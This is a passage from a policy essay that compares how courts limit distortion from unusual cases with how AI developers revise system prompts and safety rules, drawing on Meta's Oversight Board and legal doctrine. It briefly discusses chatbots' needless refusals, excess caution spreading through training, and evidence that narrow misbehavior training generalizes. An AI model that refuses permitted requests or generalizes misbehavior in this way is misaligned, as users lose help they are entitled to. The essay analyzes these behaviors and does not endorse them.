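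Schauer's argument implies, though, that a judge who explains her decision also spreads any distortion to more cases. She could limit this effect by explaining less, or by deciding without an opinion, as federal appeals courts often do.

A developer gains little by withholding its reasons. A judge who gives no reasons may avoid making a general rule, but a developer that edits a system prompt has made one whether or not it explains the edit. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the edit responds to one bad week or a study of a million conversations, so they can't object that the case behind it was unusual. Withholding reasons therefore makes distortion more likely to last, even if it doesn't affect how often distortion begins.

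Published reasons could also be misleading, because a company facing lawsuits has an incentive to describe every change as a routine improvement. They would be more useful if the developer stated how many cases it reviewed, how it found them, and how the change affected its model's responses to harmless requests.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up an Oversight Board that falls between a court and a company's own staff. The board's members are outside experts who review Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. It began accepting appeals in October 2020. Users must first go through Meta's own appeal process, so the appeals that reach the board are already a selected group.

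The Board then chooses which appeals to hear. Its charter directs it toward cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies. It looks for cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's rules. By the end of 2021, users had sent it more than a million appeals and it had published 20 decisions. It later added shorter and faster types of decision.

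Meta (2025) also refers cases to the Board, and it describes the Board's rulings as covering "some of the most difficult content decisions" Meta makes. Current events also influence which cases the Board picks. In a year of many elections, it picked cases on voter fraud, misinformation and political satire, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025).

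These criteria favor important or borderline cases, which Shahshahani expects to distort rules most often. Drawing appeals at random would produce more typical cases. But the design has a protection that courts lack, because the Board's advice on wider policy is only a recommendation. Meta has to obey only the ruling on the post itself, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can therefore do justice to one user without setting the rule for everyone, and Meta can check the advice against its own data before adopting it.

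| Feature | Oversight Board | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of cases | Selects from appeals and from Meta's referrals | A supreme court |
| Force of past rulings | Highly persuasive for the Board in similar cases; advice on policy does not bind Meta | In between |
| View of other cases | Depends on what Meta shares | A court |
| Opposing arguments | Statements from users, answers from Meta, public comments | In between |
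| Reasons | Published with its decisions | A court |

*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by December 2025. A response may be a refusal, so the number doesn't show how many rules changed. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that in 2024 Meta gave it the most detailed data so far on how its recommendations affected users. Such data could show the Board whether a policy drawn from one case had worked for other people.

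Evelyn Douek, a law professor, doubts that reviewing cases one by one can provide adequate oversight. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argued that people wrongly picture content moderation as a series of small trials about speech. Platforms make huge numbers of decisions, mostly by software, and the most important choices come earlier, such as how many reviewers to hire for each language and how confident the software must be before it removes a post. Correcting a decision about one post afterward doesn't change those choices, and may reassure the public that somebody is overseeing them. She proposed that platforms instead publish plans and reports on their whole systems, and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those with commercial or political aims.

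Her criticism fits AI developers at least as well. A chatbot's tendency to refuse comes from its training and filter settings, and no single conversation shows whether the overall balance is right. She had also argued that mistakes are inevitable at such a scale, so a platform must choose which kind it prefers. AI developers face such a choice between harmful answers and needless refusals.

A single case can still reveal a fault in a system. In one early case, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian post about breast cancer symptoms, mistaking it for forbidden nudity. Instagram restored the post before the Board ruled, but the Board still decided the case and recommended better detection of text in images, which would also protect other people's posts. Douek could reply that a routine audit would have found the same fault, along with others that no appeal had raised.

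Later events support her doubts about how far such a body can reach. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking program without waiting for a case. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports that three months later the Board called the decision hasty. Jan Penfrat, of the digital-rights group EDRi, told reporters that effective oversight would have to be much bigger and faster, with power to change Meta's systems. According to Digital Journal (2025), the Board now plans to look more closely at AI products and thinks some chatbot harms resemble those it has already dealt with on social media.

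### What the courts' safeguards would cost a developer

Judges have several ways to limit the damage a single case can do. One, which Schauer recommends, is delay. The Supreme Court can let lower courts work through a question for some years before it takes a case, so that it knows whether the facts are typical.

In Babcock v. Jackson (1963), a New Yorker was hurt on a weekend trip to Ontario while riding with New York friends. Ontario's law barred passengers from suing their drivers, but New York's highest court applied New York law because New York had the stronger interest. This approach was easy to apply when everyone involved came from one place, but later accidents mixed drivers and passengers from different states, and the judges disagreed about what it required. In 1969, one judge complained that accidental facts had produced an unworkable rule. In 1972, after several such cases,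 the court adopted more definite rules.

A developer that waits leaves a known failure in place. Suppose the failure does 10 units of harm a week. A hurried rule would stop it but do 4 units of needless harm a week in other conversations. A careful rule would stop it without that added harm but take six weeks to write.

| Response | Harm over 30 weeks |
|---|---|
| Adopt the hasty rule and keep it | 120 |
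| Change nothing until the careful rule is ready | 60 |
| Use the hasty rule for six weeks, then replace it | 24 |

The last option is the best, and it suits a developer better than a court because a developer can give a rule an expiry date. But the developer may never replace the stopgap, because few people push for the careful rule once press coverage ends. A stopgap that lasts 30 weeks does five times the harm of one that lasts six weeks.

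Waiting also helps only if the new cases are more representative than the old ones. Twenty more complaints from the same skewed source would make a developer more confident but not more accurate. Schauer adds that people may interpret every later case in light of the first. A developer should therefore use the delay to sample ordinary conversations, and have people who know little about the incident review them.

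Judges can also rule narrowly, deciding only what the present facts require. In *How Atypical, Hard Cases Make Bad Law*, Thomas says that conservative and liberal justices alike endorse such modesty, but that the Supreme Court has never developed effective doctrine to achieve it. A developer could limit a new rule to the product, age group or type of request in which the failure occurred, as X did when it restricted edits that put people in revealing clothing.

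A drawback of narrow rules is that similar failures just outside them continue. The rules also accumulate until they conflict and somebody has to reorganize them. Narrow wording doesn't guarantee a narrow effect either, because a trained model may generalize from it. Caputo cites evidence that training a model to misbehave in one small area can make it misbehave in others. Excess caution might spread in the same way, so a developer would have to test the model on related subjects rather than rely on the rule's wording.

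An equitable exception excuses one person from a rule without changing the rule. Kull (2022) describes this as the most characteristic work of traditional equity, a body of English law that let judges correct a generally suitable rule when it would be unjust to particular parties. Such an exception can also protect the rule. If the court in Shahshahani's model could excuse a deserving claimant, it would not need to move its cutoff for everyone else.

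A developer could let staff grant exceptions, such as giving a verified security researcher answers that other users can't get, or let the model itself depart from a default when the circumstances are unusual enough. But staff can handle only a small number of requests, and a model usually can't check what users tell it. Suppose 1,000 users claim to be nurses to get fuller answers about dangerous doses. Each honest nurse benefits by 1 unit and each liar does 100 units of harm. If 20 are lying, the exception brings 980 units of benefit and 2,000 of harm. The exception is worth having only if fewer than about 1 in 100 lie, and that share will probably rise once people learn which claim works. Exceptions are therefore safest where someone can verify the claim or a lie would do little damage.

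Finally, a court might answer a legal question before any dispute arises. Federal courts refuse to give such advisory opinions, partly because they think a concrete dispute informs a judge, but Massachusetts lets its governor and legislature request them from the state's highest court. If real cases mislead as well as inform, as Schauer argues, that reason for refusing is weaker.

Meta has used its Board this way, asking for help with "fundamental guiding principles" for introducing user-written fact-checks in other countries and with identifying places where the scheme might be unsuitable. An AI developer gives itself an advisory opinion whenever it writes a rule for an unreleased product. It could also ask outsiders to rule on a set of invented conversations before launch, when there is no pressure from victims or news coverage to reach a particular answer.

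Inventing cases before a launch takes time, and some of the work will go into problems that never occur. Schauer warns that invented cases can mislead too, and the first to come to mind may be based on last month's incident. Even a well-chosen set can't include uses nobody has thought of yet, so a developer would still have to compare its invented conversations with real ones after release.
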